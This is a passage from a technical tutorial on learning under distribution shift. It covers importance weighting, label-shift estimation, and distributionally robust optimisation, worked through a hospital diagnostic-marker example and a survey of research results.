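Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because it depends more on some records than on others. A common summary is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted records that would be equally informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{1+\chi^2(Q\,\|\,P)}.$$

The chi-square divergence between the two marker distributions is 0.25, so the effective sample size is 8,000, or 80% of the 10,000 records.

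It falls quickly if the marker is rarer in the training hospital. In the following table, the disease rates and the test hospital's 40% stay fixed, and there are 10,000 training records. The last column is the standard error of the marker rule's weighted error, whose expected value is 22% in every row.

| Carriers in training | Weight of a carrier | Weight of others | Effective sample size | Standard error |
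|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0.75 | 8,000 | 0.6 points |
| 5% | 8 | 0.63 | 2,794 | 1.1 points |
| 1% | 40 | 0.61 | 611 | 2.5 points |
| 0.1% | 400 | 0.60 | 62 | 8.0 points |

In the last row, about ten carriers represent 40% of the test patients, so one wrong diagnosis among them changes the estimated error by 4 percentage points.

With continuous inputs, the variance can be infinite. Finite-sample bounds require the average squared weight under the training distribution to be finite, a condition that often fails in practice according to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017). If the training and test inputs follow normal distributions with the same mean, the condition fails when the test variance is at least twice the training variance.

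Capping the weights reduces the noise but introduces bias. In the last row, capping the weights at 50 and rescaling them to average 1 would give an estimated error of about 12% instead of 22%. Lipton and colleagues remark that a developer may prefer the biased result of unweighted training to a high-variance weighted result.

### Inputs that never occur in training

Suppose the training hospital had no carriers. Each of its records would then have weight 0.6, and the marker rule's weighted error would be $0.6\times0.1=0.06$. This figure leaves out the carriers, who are 40% of the test patients. The rule's error on carriers is unknown, so its true error over all test patients could be anywhere between 0.06 and 0.46.

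The effective sample size does not reveal the problem here, because all the weights are equal and it is therefore 100%. The average weight does reveal it, since it should be 1 and is only 0.6, but not if the software rescales the weights to average 1. The test inputs are therefore worth checking as well as the training weights. If the classifier that separates the hospitals is almost certain about many test inputs, the training records contain nothing comparable to them.

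Liu and Ziebart illustrate the danger of importance weighting with 100 points in two dimensions. The training distribution lies inside a broader test distribution, and 5% of the labels are noise. Importance weighting led to confident predictions across the whole test region, including the parts without training data. It had a higher log loss than a predictor that extrapolated less far.

The covariate shift assumption may also be false, and we cannot detect this from the weights, because they are 2 and 0.75 whatever the disease rates in the test hospital are. In the earlier pair of cut-off tasks, the same reweighting removed all test errors in one task and made every prediction wrong in the other.

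### Estimating the label frequencies under label shift

Under label shift, the importance weight depends on the label, $w_y=Q(y)/P(y)$. The developer has no test labels, but can estimate the weights using an existing classifier's predictions. Lipton and colleagues call their method black-box shift estimation because it needs only the classifier's outputs. In their example, a model is trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients, and the task is to estimate how many actually have it.

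A prediction $\hat y$ depends on the true label only through the input. If ill patients have the same distribution of inputs in both hospitals, the classifier must therefore miss the same proportion of them in both, and the same holds for false alarms among healthy patients. The frequency of each prediction in the test hospital is then

$$Q(\hat y=i)=\sum_j P(\hat y=i,\,y=j)\,w_j.$$

The numbers $P(\hat y=i,y=j)$ form the confusion matrix, which the developer estimates from labelled training records. The left-hand side comes from the unlabelled test inputs. For the marker rule, the equations are

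$$0.12\,w_{\text{ill}}+0.08\,w_{\text{healthy}}=0.40,\qquad 0.08\,w_{\text{ill}}+0.72\,w_{\text{healthy}}=0.60,$$

with the solution $w_{\text{ill}}=3$ and $w_{\text{healthy}}=0.5$. These weights match the earlier solution of $0.6\pi+0.1(1-\pi)=0.4$, in which the share of ill patients triples to $\pi=60\%$. The marker rule's weighted error is $3\times0.08+0.5\times0.08=0.28$, as before, and the effective sample size is 50%.

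These weights do change the predictions of a flexible model. Among carriers, the estimated disease risk rises from 60% to $0.36/0.40=90\%$, and among other patients it rises from 10% to $0.24/0.60=40\%$.

The full algorithm of Lipton and colleagues has four steps:

1. Split the labelled data at random into two halves and train a classifier on one of them.
2. Estimate the confusion matrix on the other half, and the frequency of each prediction on the test inputs.
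3. If the confusion matrix is too close to being non-invertible, leave all weights at 1. Otherwise solve the equations.
4. Replace negative weights by 0 and train again with the weighted losses.

Besides label shift, the method requires that every label in the test hospital also occurs in training, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. With two labels, the matrix is invertible if the classifier predicts "disease" at different rates for ill and healthy patients, even if it is biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated. Accuracy does not guarantee invertibility, though. A classifier that labels everybody healthy has an error of only 20% in the training hospital, but its predictions are the same whatever the share of ill patients, so its matrix is not invertible. With many labels, the same problem arises when the classifier never predicts a rare one. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the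 classifier's predicted probabilities instead of its final guesses, or merging labels that it cannot separate.

An invertible matrix can still give a poor estimate. In the hospital example, solving for the share of ill patients means dividing by $0.6-0.1=0.5$, which doubles any error in the observed share of carriers. With 1,000 test patients, the standard error of the estimate is about 3 percentage points. If 25% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones carried the marker, the divisor would be 0.05 and the standard error would be about 27 points. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes that errors in the confusion matrix grow in the same way.

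Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound for $n$ labelled examples, $m$ test inputs and $k$ labels. With high probability and for some constant $C$,

$$\|\hat w-w\|^2\le\frac{C}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right),$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. It is 0 for "everybody is healthy", about 0.11 for the marker rule and 0.20 for a perfect diagnosis. Since it requires no test labels, the developer can use it to choose between classifiers before applying the method.

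Negative weights are worth checking before step 4 replaces them with 0, because they can be evidence against label shift. Under label shift, the share of carriers in any hospital must lie between the 10% found among healthy patients and the 60% found among ill ones. A share of 8% would imply that −4% of patients are ill. In a small sample this may be due to chance, but in a large one it refutes label shift.

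An older approach, expectation-maximisation, uses predicted probabilities, which must be well calibrated. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) describes how it alternates between two steps. The first averages the predicted disease probabilities over the test patients to estimate the share who are ill, and the second uses this share to correct each patient's probability. In the hospital example, the first average is $0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.1=30\%$, which is the answer under covariate shift. The next estimates are about 38% and 45%, and they converge to 60%. The model does not need retraining, because multiplying each label's probability by that label's weight and rescaling corrects the prediction. For a carrier, the products are $0.6\times3=1.8$ and $0.4\times0.5=0.2$, which gives 90% again.

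Lipton and colleagues tested their method on images of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They created the shifts themselves by changing how often each category appeared. The experiments therefore show that the method works when label shift holds, but give little evidence of how often it holds. The paper still recommends the method as one of the first things to try even when label shift does not hold. This advice seems risky, because if the shift in the hospital example is actually covariate shift, the method estimates that 60% of patients are ill when only 30% are.

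### Networks that fit every training example

Importance weights work by changing which training errors a model makes when it cannot avoid them all. A large neural network can often classify all its training examples correctly, and then there are no errors for the weights to change.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The effect of the weights also faded in a language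 model trained to recognise paraphrases.

The form of the usual loss explains this. Let $m$ be an example's margin, the amount by which the model's score favours the correct label. For large margins, the log loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight of 256 turns it into

$$256\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-5.5)}.$$

The weighted example has the same loss as an unweighted one whose margin is 5.5 smaller. If the model can separate the training data, further training keeps increasing all the margins, so a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less and less. For linear models, the boundary provably ends up as far as possible from the nearest training points, whatever the weights. Tripling an example's weight is like adding two copies of it, which does not change where the nearest points are.

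Byrd and Lipton restored part of the effect of the importance weights with an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters and so limits the margins. But the effect then depends on the size of the penalty, and they ask how to choose one that produces the correct weighting. Batch normalisation also restored part of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

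Wang and colleagues blame the exponential loss and replace it with one that falls as a power of the margin. With a loss of $1/m$, a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, and this effect does not fade as margins grow. They prove that, for a linear model trained on two clusters of very unequal size, the maximum-margin boundary misclassifies at least one eighth of a balanced test set, while the new loss with suitable weights brings the error towards zero as the sample grows. On two image data sets, neural networks trained with their weighted loss were up to 9% more accurate than those trained with the weighted standard loss.

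The proof for their remedy uses the cube of the ratio between the class sizes, so a tenfold imbalance requires a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. That weight is no longer the ratio of test to training probability, so estimating this ratio correctly is not enough to determine how to train the model.

Evaluation avoids the difficulty because the network has not fitted the held-out records, so a weighted average of its errors on them still estimates the test error. Correcting predicted probabilities under label shift also avoids it, because the correction takes place after training. The difficulty cannot arise with the single marker, since no model can correctly fit every patient when some have the same marker result but different diagnoses.

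### How often real shifts fit the assumptions

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues measured which kind of shift causes the loss of accuracy in real tabular data. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five data sets: three from the US census, one on road accidents and one on taxi rides. They trained 22 kinds of algorithm, in more than 86,000 configurations, on data from one state, city or period and tested them on data from others.

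They separated the causes with a decomposition that needs labels from both distributions. It compares training and test labels on a shared distribution of inputs, proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. In the hospital example, 28% of patients in this shared distribution carry the marker. Suppose the disease rate among carriers is 60% in the training hospital and 40% in the test hospital, as in the example with the unrecorded ages. The marker rule's error then rises from 16% to 18.4% when the inputs change to the shared distribution, to 24% when the disease rates change, and to 30% when the inputs change to those of the test hospital. Conditional shift accounts for 5.6 of the 14 points, or 40%.

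The table shows the results for seven selected shifts, using the best configuration of XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

| Prediction | From → to | Fall in accuracy | Share due to conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Long taxi ride | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
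| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Severe accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger → older (constructed) | 11.2 points | 0% |

Covariate shift dominates only in the comparison over time and in the shift that the researchers constructed by sampling different age groups. The paper reports 169 pairs with a fall of more than 8 points, and conditional shift caused over half of the fall in 87.2% of them, though the paper's introduction gives 80%. Many pairs share a training state, so they are not independent evidence, and most of the data come from the United States. Zeng, Liu and colleagues based the similar finding mentioned earlier, from *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, on a larger set of 7,650 pairs from the three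 census data sets.

This is strong evidence against assuming covariate shift for tabular data, but it does not settle how common label shift is. Label shift changes the probability of each label given the input, so the decomposition counts it as conditional shift.

One case suggests a cause that neither assumption covers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), continuing the WhyShift study in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, suspected that English proficiency affects incomes differently in California and Puerto Rico. When they added it to the inputs, all 22 algorithms improved significantly in Puerto Rico, but there was no significant improvement in South Dakota. Lipton and colleagues themselves point out that neither covariate shift nor label shift holds when an unrecorded variable affects both the inputs and the label.

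Methods designed for robustness did not solve the problem either. In WhyShift, methods for distributionally robust optimisation did well on some shifts and badly on others, and their results depended heavily on how they were configured. Methods for unbalanced classes and for fairness performed about as well as the ordinary XGBoost model they were built on. Tree-based methods had competitive accuracy in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy as other methods between training and test, so they probably just fitted the training distribution better.

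The August 2025 version of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* extends the comparison to eight data sets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Wang and colleagues again find that conditional shift is the most common kind and that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how its settings were chosen mattered more than the shape or size of the set of distributions.

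That result is evidence against the sets these methods used, which contained no information about the test distribution. The worst-case methods improved markedly when the researchers chose the settings using labelled test data. Labels also helped more directly, and 250 labelled examples from the part of the population where conditional shift was strongest improved accuracy more than 250 chosen at random.

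Without such labels, the test hospital's developer has to choose between weights that give an estimated error of 22% for the marker rule and weights that give 28%. If an unrecorded difference in age has lowered the disease rate among carriers, the error is 30%, which neither set of weights gives. The standard errors of the weighted estimates do not include this uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the chosen assumption about the shift were true. A developer who cannot defend either assumption can use distributionally robust optimisation over a set of distributions that contains all three possibilities.

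## Training against every distribution within a divergence

In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the developer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ of possible test distributions, for example one that covers covariate shift, label shift and the hidden difference in age, and looks for the predictor whose worst risk over this set is smallest:

$$\min_h V(h),\qquad V(h)=\max_{Q'\in\mathcal U}R_{Q'}(h).$$

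Training against every distribution within a divergence is a game in which the developer picks a predictor and an imagined adversary then picks the distribution on which the predictor does worst. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, trace such problems to the origins of game theory in the 1940s.

If the test distribution $Q$ lies in the set, then $R_Q(h)\le V(h)$, because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value for any of its members. This holds for every predictor, including one trained in the ordinary way, and it does not require covariate shift or label shift. If $Q$ lies outside the set, $V(h)$ does not bound the test risk. The developer also has to estimate $V(h)$ from a finite number of records, which introduces some sampling error.

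### What the radius means

Most uncertainty sets contain every distribution within a given divergence of the training distribution. The largest divergence allowed is the radius $r$. For total variation, it is the share of patients one would have to replace to turn one hospital's table into the other's. The worst replacement swaps patients whom the rule classifies correctly for patients whom it misclassifies, so for the marker rule

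$$V(h)=0.16+r.$$

Covariate shift and the hidden difference in age each require replacing 20% of the patients in the training table, and label shift requires replacing 40%. A radius of 0.20 therefore covers the first two and certifies an error of at most 36%. Covering label shift as well requires a radius of 0.40, which raises the bound to 56%.

If the developer chooses a radius of 0.20 and the hospitals differ by label shift, the true error of 28% is below the certified 36%. But this is luck, because the rule's error is 56% at other hospitals the same distance away. The marker results rule out a radius below 0.20, but they cannot show whether 0.20 is enough.

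### Sets that reweight the training examples

The chi-square divergence gives a smoother objective. Let $w=q'/p$ be the weight that a distribution $Q'$ gives to each combination of input and label. The weights average 1 under $P$, so

$$R_{Q'}(h)=R_P(h)+\mathbb E_P\bigl[(w-1)(\ell-R_P(h))\bigr]\le R_P(h)+\sqrt{\chi^2(Q'\|P)}\;\mathrm{sd}_P(\ell),$$

where $\mathrm{sd}_P(\ell)$ is the standard deviation of the loss. The inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The adversary can reach the bound by making $w-1$ proportional to $\ell-R_P(h)$, unless this would make some weights negative. For a chi-square radius $\rho$ that is not too large, the developer therefore minimises the mean loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times its standard deviation. The marker rule's loss has a standard deviation of 0.367.

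Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. It corresponds to a set in which no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$, which is the set of all subpopulations that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the training population. It can be calculated from

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(h)=\min_\eta\Bigl\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_P\bigl[\max(\ell-\eta,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

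The best $\eta$ is the cut-off above which the worst fraction $\alpha$ of losses lies. A training algorithm alternates between adjusting $\eta$ and updating the predictor on the examples whose loss exceeds $\eta$. With 0-1 loss, CVaR is the error rate divided by $\alpha$, capped at 1.

The following table shows the smallest set of each kind that contains each possible test hospital, and the error it certifies for the marker rule.

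| Test hospital | True error | Total variation | Chi-square | Largest weight (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 22% | 0.20: 36% | 0.25: 34% | 2: 32% |
| Hidden age difference | 30% | 0.20: 36% | 0.38: 39% | 3: 48% |
| Label shift | 28% | 0.40: 56% | 1.00: 53% | 3: 48% |

CVaR gives the best certificate for all three hospitals together but the worst for the age difference alone, because that difference makes healthy carriers three times as common as in the training hospital. With 10,000 records, the standard error of the marker rule's 16% is about 0.4 percentage points, and a largest weight of 3 triples this to 1.1 points.

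These sets can include any change in the mix of patients, even one whose cause nobody recorded, but not patients who never occur in training. In practice the set is centred on the training records, and Chen and Paschalidis warn that the adversary can then only reweight these records, which may hurt performance on new cases. For example, if the test hospital's thermometer added 0.01 degrees to every reading, the hospital's data would fall outside every chi-square or CVaR set.

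Reweighting by loss also gives more influence to records with a wrong diagnosis. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that outliers tend to dominate the worst case, and that the DORO method therefore discards a fraction of the examples with the highest loss. This risks discarding rare kinds of patients too, since their loss can be as high as that of a recording error.

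### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

In all three columns of the table, the certified error depends only on the rule's training error. "Everybody is healthy" has a training error of 20%, compared with 16% for the marker rule, so its certified error is also higher at every radius until both reach 100%. Choosing the most robust of the four rules therefore gives the same rule as ordinary training.

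In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove that, with 0-1 loss, minimising the worst-case error over all distributions within a given f-divergence is the same as minimising the ordinary error, as long as the worst-case error is below 1. The f-divergences include KL and chi-square. With 0-1 loss, each example is either right or wrong, so the adversary can raise the error only by moving probability from the right examples to the wrong ones. How much the error can rise depends only on how many examples were wrong to begin with.

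Training normally uses a smoother loss, such as the logistic loss, for which Hu and colleagues have two results. If the model can represent any function and the developer knows the training distribution exactly, the robust solution makes the same final guesses as the best ordinary classifier. If the model is limited and outputs a single score, every stationary point of the robust problem (a point where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss, which penalises badly predicted examples more heavily. A steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without making its final guesses more robust.

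Their experimental results are consistent with this. On eight data sets, linear models trained against a KL ball of radius 0.5 had a higher average error on the training distribution than ordinary models. The first theorem implies that their worst-case error over that ball was higher too. This may partly explain why robust methods did no better than ordinary ones on the tabular shifts discussed earlier.

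The result doesn't affect the certificate, since the 36% for the marker rule is valid however the developer arrived at the rule. The result also concerns final guesses, while many users need probabilities. Suppose the developer minimises the worst-case log loss over a total-variation ball of radius 0.20. The worst distribution replaces healthy non-carriers with ill ones until $0.28/0.80=35\%$ of non-carriers are ill. The robust forecast is therefore 60% for carriers and 35% for non-carriers, instead of 60% and 10%. The final guesses stay the same because 35% is below one half, but a doctor who scans anyone with a risk above 20% would now scan every patient.

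### Known groups

Hu and colleagues blame the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. They propose that the user sort the training data into groups, for example by the time or place of collection, and assume that only the sizes of the groups change. For a chi-square radius $\delta$ that is not too large, the worst-case risk is then

$$V(h)=R_P(h)+\sqrt\delta\,\sqrt{\sum_g P(g)\,\bigl(R_g(h)-R_P(h)\bigr)^2},$$

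where $R_g$ is the risk within group $g$. The spread of the risks between groups has replaced the spread of the losses between individual patients. Two classifiers with the same overall error can now have different worst cases, so the theorem no longer applies.

Suppose the training hospital did record its carriers' ages. The marker rule's error is 20% for older carriers, 80% for younger carriers and 10% for everyone else. The chi-square divergence between the group sizes of the two hospitals in the hidden-age example is 0.65. The formula then gives a worst-case error of 30.1%, close to the true error of 30% at the test hospital. Without the groups, the smallest chi-square set that contained the test hospital gave a worst-case error of 39%.

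Hu and colleagues used the true classes as groups and a KL radius of 0.5 in their experiments. Compared with ordinary training, their method reduced the worst-case error on seven of the eight data sets. On a data set of adult incomes, the worst-case error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the error without shift rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. The test shifts came from the same set the method had trained against, so the results show that the optimisation works but give no evidence that real shifts lie in such a set.

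Group DRO, as most authors use the term, puts no limit on the change in group sizes. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as a search over weighted combinations of the groups. The worst combination puts all the weight on the worst group, so the objective is

$$\min_h\max_g R_g(h).$$

A common algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it multiplies every weight by the exponential of the step size times that group's average loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the model on the weighted loss. In the age example, if the predictor sees only the marker, group DRO would toss a coin for each carrier and predict that all other patients are healthy. Its error is 50% for both groups of carriers and 10% for the rest, so its error on any mixture of the three groups is at most 50%, compared with 80%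 for the marker rule.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) states that group DRO needs group labels for all training and validation examples. It also notes that a large network can memorise the examples of a small group. The group weights then have no training error to correct, as with importance weights. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports Sagawa and colleagues' finding that group DRO gave good worst-group results on new data when they combined it with strong regularisation.

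Developers of large language models use group DRO for a different purpose. DoReMi runs it on a small model to decide how much text from each domain should go into a larger model's training data. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, grouped mathematics problems by how often the model currently solved them and gave more weight to groups with a high loss. They tested this on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The proportion of problems that a model solved at least once in eight attempts was 9% to 13% higher, in relative terms, than with standard training. A separate method, which gave harder groups more attempts during training, achieved similar gains. Because the groups change as the model improves, neither method trains against a fixed set of test distributions, and the results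 don't guarantee performance on a new distribution.

### Robustness to any label frequencies

When the groups are the labels, the set describes label shift with unknown label frequencies. The marker rule misses 40% of ill patients and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones. If a share $\pi$ of patients is ill, its error is $0.4\pi+0.1(1-\pi)=0.1+0.3\pi$. A KL ball of radius 0.38 around the training frequencies reaches $\pi=60\%$. The certified error is then 28%, which equals the rule's true error under label shift to $\pi=60\%$.

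At radii above about 0.57, where more than 69% of patients can be ill, the robust predictor still predicts disease for all carriers, but also for 23% of other patients, chosen at random. Its error is then about 31% for both ill and healthy patients, so it is 31% whatever the label frequencies are. The developer can guarantee this without any test inputs, and it is a much better certificate than the 56% from total variation. However, if nothing has shifted, the error is 31% instead of 16%. If the hospitals actually differ by covariate shift, which is outside this set, the error is 33% and the certificate is wrong.

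With many labels, the adversary needs an efficient way to find the worst frequencies. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, developed an algorithm called AdvShift that repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and multiply each loss by $\pi(y)/P(y)$, where $\pi$ contains the adversary's current label frequencies.
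2. Update the network on the weighted losses.
3. Multiply each $\pi(y)$ by the exponential of that label's average loss times a step size.
4. Pull $\pi$ back towards the training frequencies if their KL divergence exceeds $r$, and rescale it to add up to 1.

The AdvShift experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs on which a standard network has an average error of about 24% but about 80% on some classes. Each trained network was scored by searching for the label frequencies that produced the highest error within a given KL divergence. AdvShift reduced this worst-case error by about 2.5 percentage points on validation images and about 8 points on training images for large shifts. Training on a fixed set of adversarial frequencies from the start did not achieve the same result, probably because the network then struggled with difficult classes too early.

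A training radius of 0.1 worked best, although the test shifts had KL divergences of up to about 3. Larger radii made training unstable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the radius did not match the level of robustness they obtained, even on the training images. For a neural network, the radius is therefore a setting to tune. To obtain a certificate, the developer should measure the trained network's error for each label on held-out records and then calculate the worst case, as was done for the marker rule above.

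### Sets that move the inputs

A Wasserstein ball allows inputs that never occurred in training, as long as they are close to inputs that did. Write $z=(x,y)$ for an example and $d$ for the distance between examples. Under mild conditions, the worst-case risk around the $n$ training examples is

$$V(h)=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Bigl\{\gamma r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_z\bigl[\ell(h,z)-\gamma\,d(z,z_i)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

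The adversary moves each training example to increase its loss, with a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of distance. The training algorithm searches for these changes, updates the predictor on the changed examples and adjusts $\gamma$ until the average distance moved is about $r$. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the worst-case risk is at most the average training loss plus $Lr$.

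For linear models, this kind of robustness is often equivalent to a familiar penalty on large coefficients. Chen and Paschalidis give an example from robust optimisation, where the adversary changes the data directly. If the adversary can change the column of values for input $i$ by a total of up to $c_i$, the robust version of least-squares regression adds the penalty $\sum_i c_i|\beta_i|$, where $\beta_i$ is that input's coefficient.

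The Wasserstein ball works well for the thermometer, since a radius of 0.01 degrees covers the shift. Whether the ball includes changes in label frequencies depends on $d$. If $d$ is infinite between examples with different labels, as when the developer only wants protection against small changes to images, every distribution in the ball has the label frequencies of the training data. Each of the three possible test hospitals has a different share of ill patients from the training hospital, so no radius would cover any of them.

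### Sets so wide that the predictor commits to nothing

A total-variation ball of radius 0.34 contains a hospital where half of the carriers and half of the other patients are ill, so the marker is useless there and every predictor is wrong half the time. Tossing a coin for each patient has an error of 50% in every hospital, which makes it the best robust predictor at any radius of 0.34 or more. The ball that covers label shift has a radius of 0.40, so DRO would select the coin toss, even though the marker rule's error is at most 30% in all three hospitals under consideration.

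The same happens to the forecasts that minimise the worst-case log loss. They start at 60% for carriers and 10% for others. At a radius of 0.20 they are 60% and 35%, and from 0.34 onwards they are 50% for everybody.

Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*, found this problem with Wasserstein balls on real data. With 20 labelled breast cancer cases and no deliberate shift, their robust model gave both classes equal probability at a radius much smaller than the distance to the test data. A small sample can be far from its own distribution, especially when there are many inputs. In $d>2$ dimensions, the typical distance shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the sample size, so with ten inputs, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many records.

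The coin is arguably the correct answer to the developer's question. If the hospital where half of each group is ill is a real possibility, no method can guarantee an error below 50%. Otherwise, the set should not include that hospital, and the developer should describe the possible shifts more precisely. The sets based on known groups and label frequencies do this, and they gave certified error bounds of 30% and 31% in the examples above. But they rely on assumptions about the shift that, like covariate shift, the developer cannot confirm from the marker results.

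### Why cross-validation cannot set the radius

Developers often choose the radius by cross-validation. They train a model with each of several radii, measure each model's error on held-out training records and keep the radius with the lowest error. But the held-out records come from $P$, so they contain no information about how far $Q$ is from $P$.

In the hospital example, every radius below 0.34 leads to the marker rule and a held-out error of 16%, while every larger radius leads to the coin and an error of 50%. Cross-validation therefore rejects the radius of 0.40 that label shift requires and cannot distinguish between 0.01 and 0.33, regardless of what the test hospital is like.

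With continuous inputs, a small positive radius often improves held-out error because it penalises overfitting. In the breast cancer example, the best-performing radius was only about 1% of the distance to the test data. Frogner and colleagues also found that models trained with a given radius could perform badly on distributions just outside it. A radius chosen by cross-validation may therefore improve predictions without giving any guarantee for the shift the developer is worried about.

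Much of the theory has the same limitation. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most existing bounds require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. This makes sense for a method that corrects sampling error, but the shift between two hospitals does not get smaller when one of them supplies more records.

Li and colleagues instead bound the loss on a given test distribution. Let $W$ be the Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $Q$, and let $R^*_P$ and $R^*_Q$ be the lowest risks that any available predictor reaches on them. For the robust predictor $\hat h$,

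$$R_Q(\hat h)-R^*_Q\le L\,\max(W-r,0)+\Lambda_r+(R^*_P-R^*_Q)+\text{sampling error},$$

where $\Lambda_r$ is the largest increase within the ball in the risk of the best training predictor. A larger radius reduces the first term and increases $\Lambda_r$. To find the best compromise, though, one needs to know $W$. The bound can also suggest a benefit or cost that doesn't exist. In the paper's own worked example, the robust method makes the same decision as ordinary training for every radius below 1, so the actual test loss is the same too.

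### Choosing the radius from other information

If the size of the shift is known but its direction is not, Li and colleagues recommend setting the radius to that size. If the direction is known but the size may be much larger than expected, their bounds can favour an alternative called robust satisficing. The developer specifies an acceptable training loss $\tau$, and the method looks for the predictor with the smallest slope $k$ such that

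$$R_{Q'}(h)\le\tau+k\,W(Q',P)$$

for every distribution $Q'$. (In practice, the training records stand in for $P$.) The guarantee then weakens gradually with distance instead of ending at the edge of a ball. It still takes an estimate of the distance to turn it into a number.

Another way to choose the radius is to simulate a shift within the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) calls many choices of radius heuristic or even arbitrary. Its method arranges the examples in each group along a line, with similar examples close together, and holds out the 20% at one end for validation. It then selects the radius that gives the highest accuracy for the minority group. This is better than holding out random records, because the validation data at least differ from the training data. It does not help if the test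 hospital differs in some other way, such as in disease rates among patients who look the same.

Two recent papers calibrate the radius on past outcomes. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a model to predict a high quantile of the forecast error and uses this as the radius, so the radius can be larger in uncertain conditions. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) selects the radius by how often the certified loss covers the average loss in fixed batches of data. Unlike ordinary cross-validation, this checks the certificate itself. The paper distinguishes covering the average of a finite batch from covering the true mean. Neither kind of calibration is informative about a shift unlike those in the calibration data.

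A manufacturer that has already supplied many hospitals may have the most useful information for setting the radius. Suppose it has labelled data from 19 earlier hospitals and can treat the new one as a random draw from the same pool of 20. The new hospital then has a 1 in 20 chance of being the farthest from the training hospital, so a radius equal to the largest of the 19 earlier distances would cover it with 95% probability, apart from errors in measuring the distances. A developer with data from only one hospital cannot set the radius this way.

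Even a well-chosen radius allows shifts of the same size in every direction, including directions that the test inputs rule out. In the hospitals that make the coin toss optimal at a radius of 0.34, between 16% and 24% of patients carry the marker, but the developer knows that 40% of patients at the test hospital carry it.

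## Narrowing the set of distributions with test inputs

With enough unlabelled test data, the developer can determine the distribution of test inputs, $Q(x)$. They can then remove from the uncertainty set every distribution whose inputs are not distributed as $Q(x)$, and guard only against the remaining uncertainty about the labels.

### Fixing the share of carriers

The marker rule is certified to have an error of at most 36% on every distribution in the total-variation ball of radius 0.20 around the training hospital. In this ball, anything from 0% to 40% of patients may carry the marker. Suppose the developer keeps only the hospitals where exactly 40% do. Raising the share of carriers from 20% to 40% uses up the whole radius, so the adversary can only replace non-carriers with carriers. It can still choose to replace healthy non-carriers, whom the rule classifies correctly, with healthy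 carriers, whom it misclassifies. This is the worst case, and the certified error is still 36%.

The narrower set still contains useful information. Ill carriers make up between 12% and 32% of patients in it, so the disease rate among carriers is between 30% and 80%. Among non-carriers, the rate is at most $0.08/0.60=13\%$. A predictor that tosses a coin for each carrier and calls everyone else healthy misclassifies on average half of the carriers (20% of all patients), whatever their disease rate. It also misclassifies the ill non-carriers, who are at most 8% of all patients. Its certified error is therefore $0.20+0.08=28\%$, the lowest that any predictor can reach on this set.

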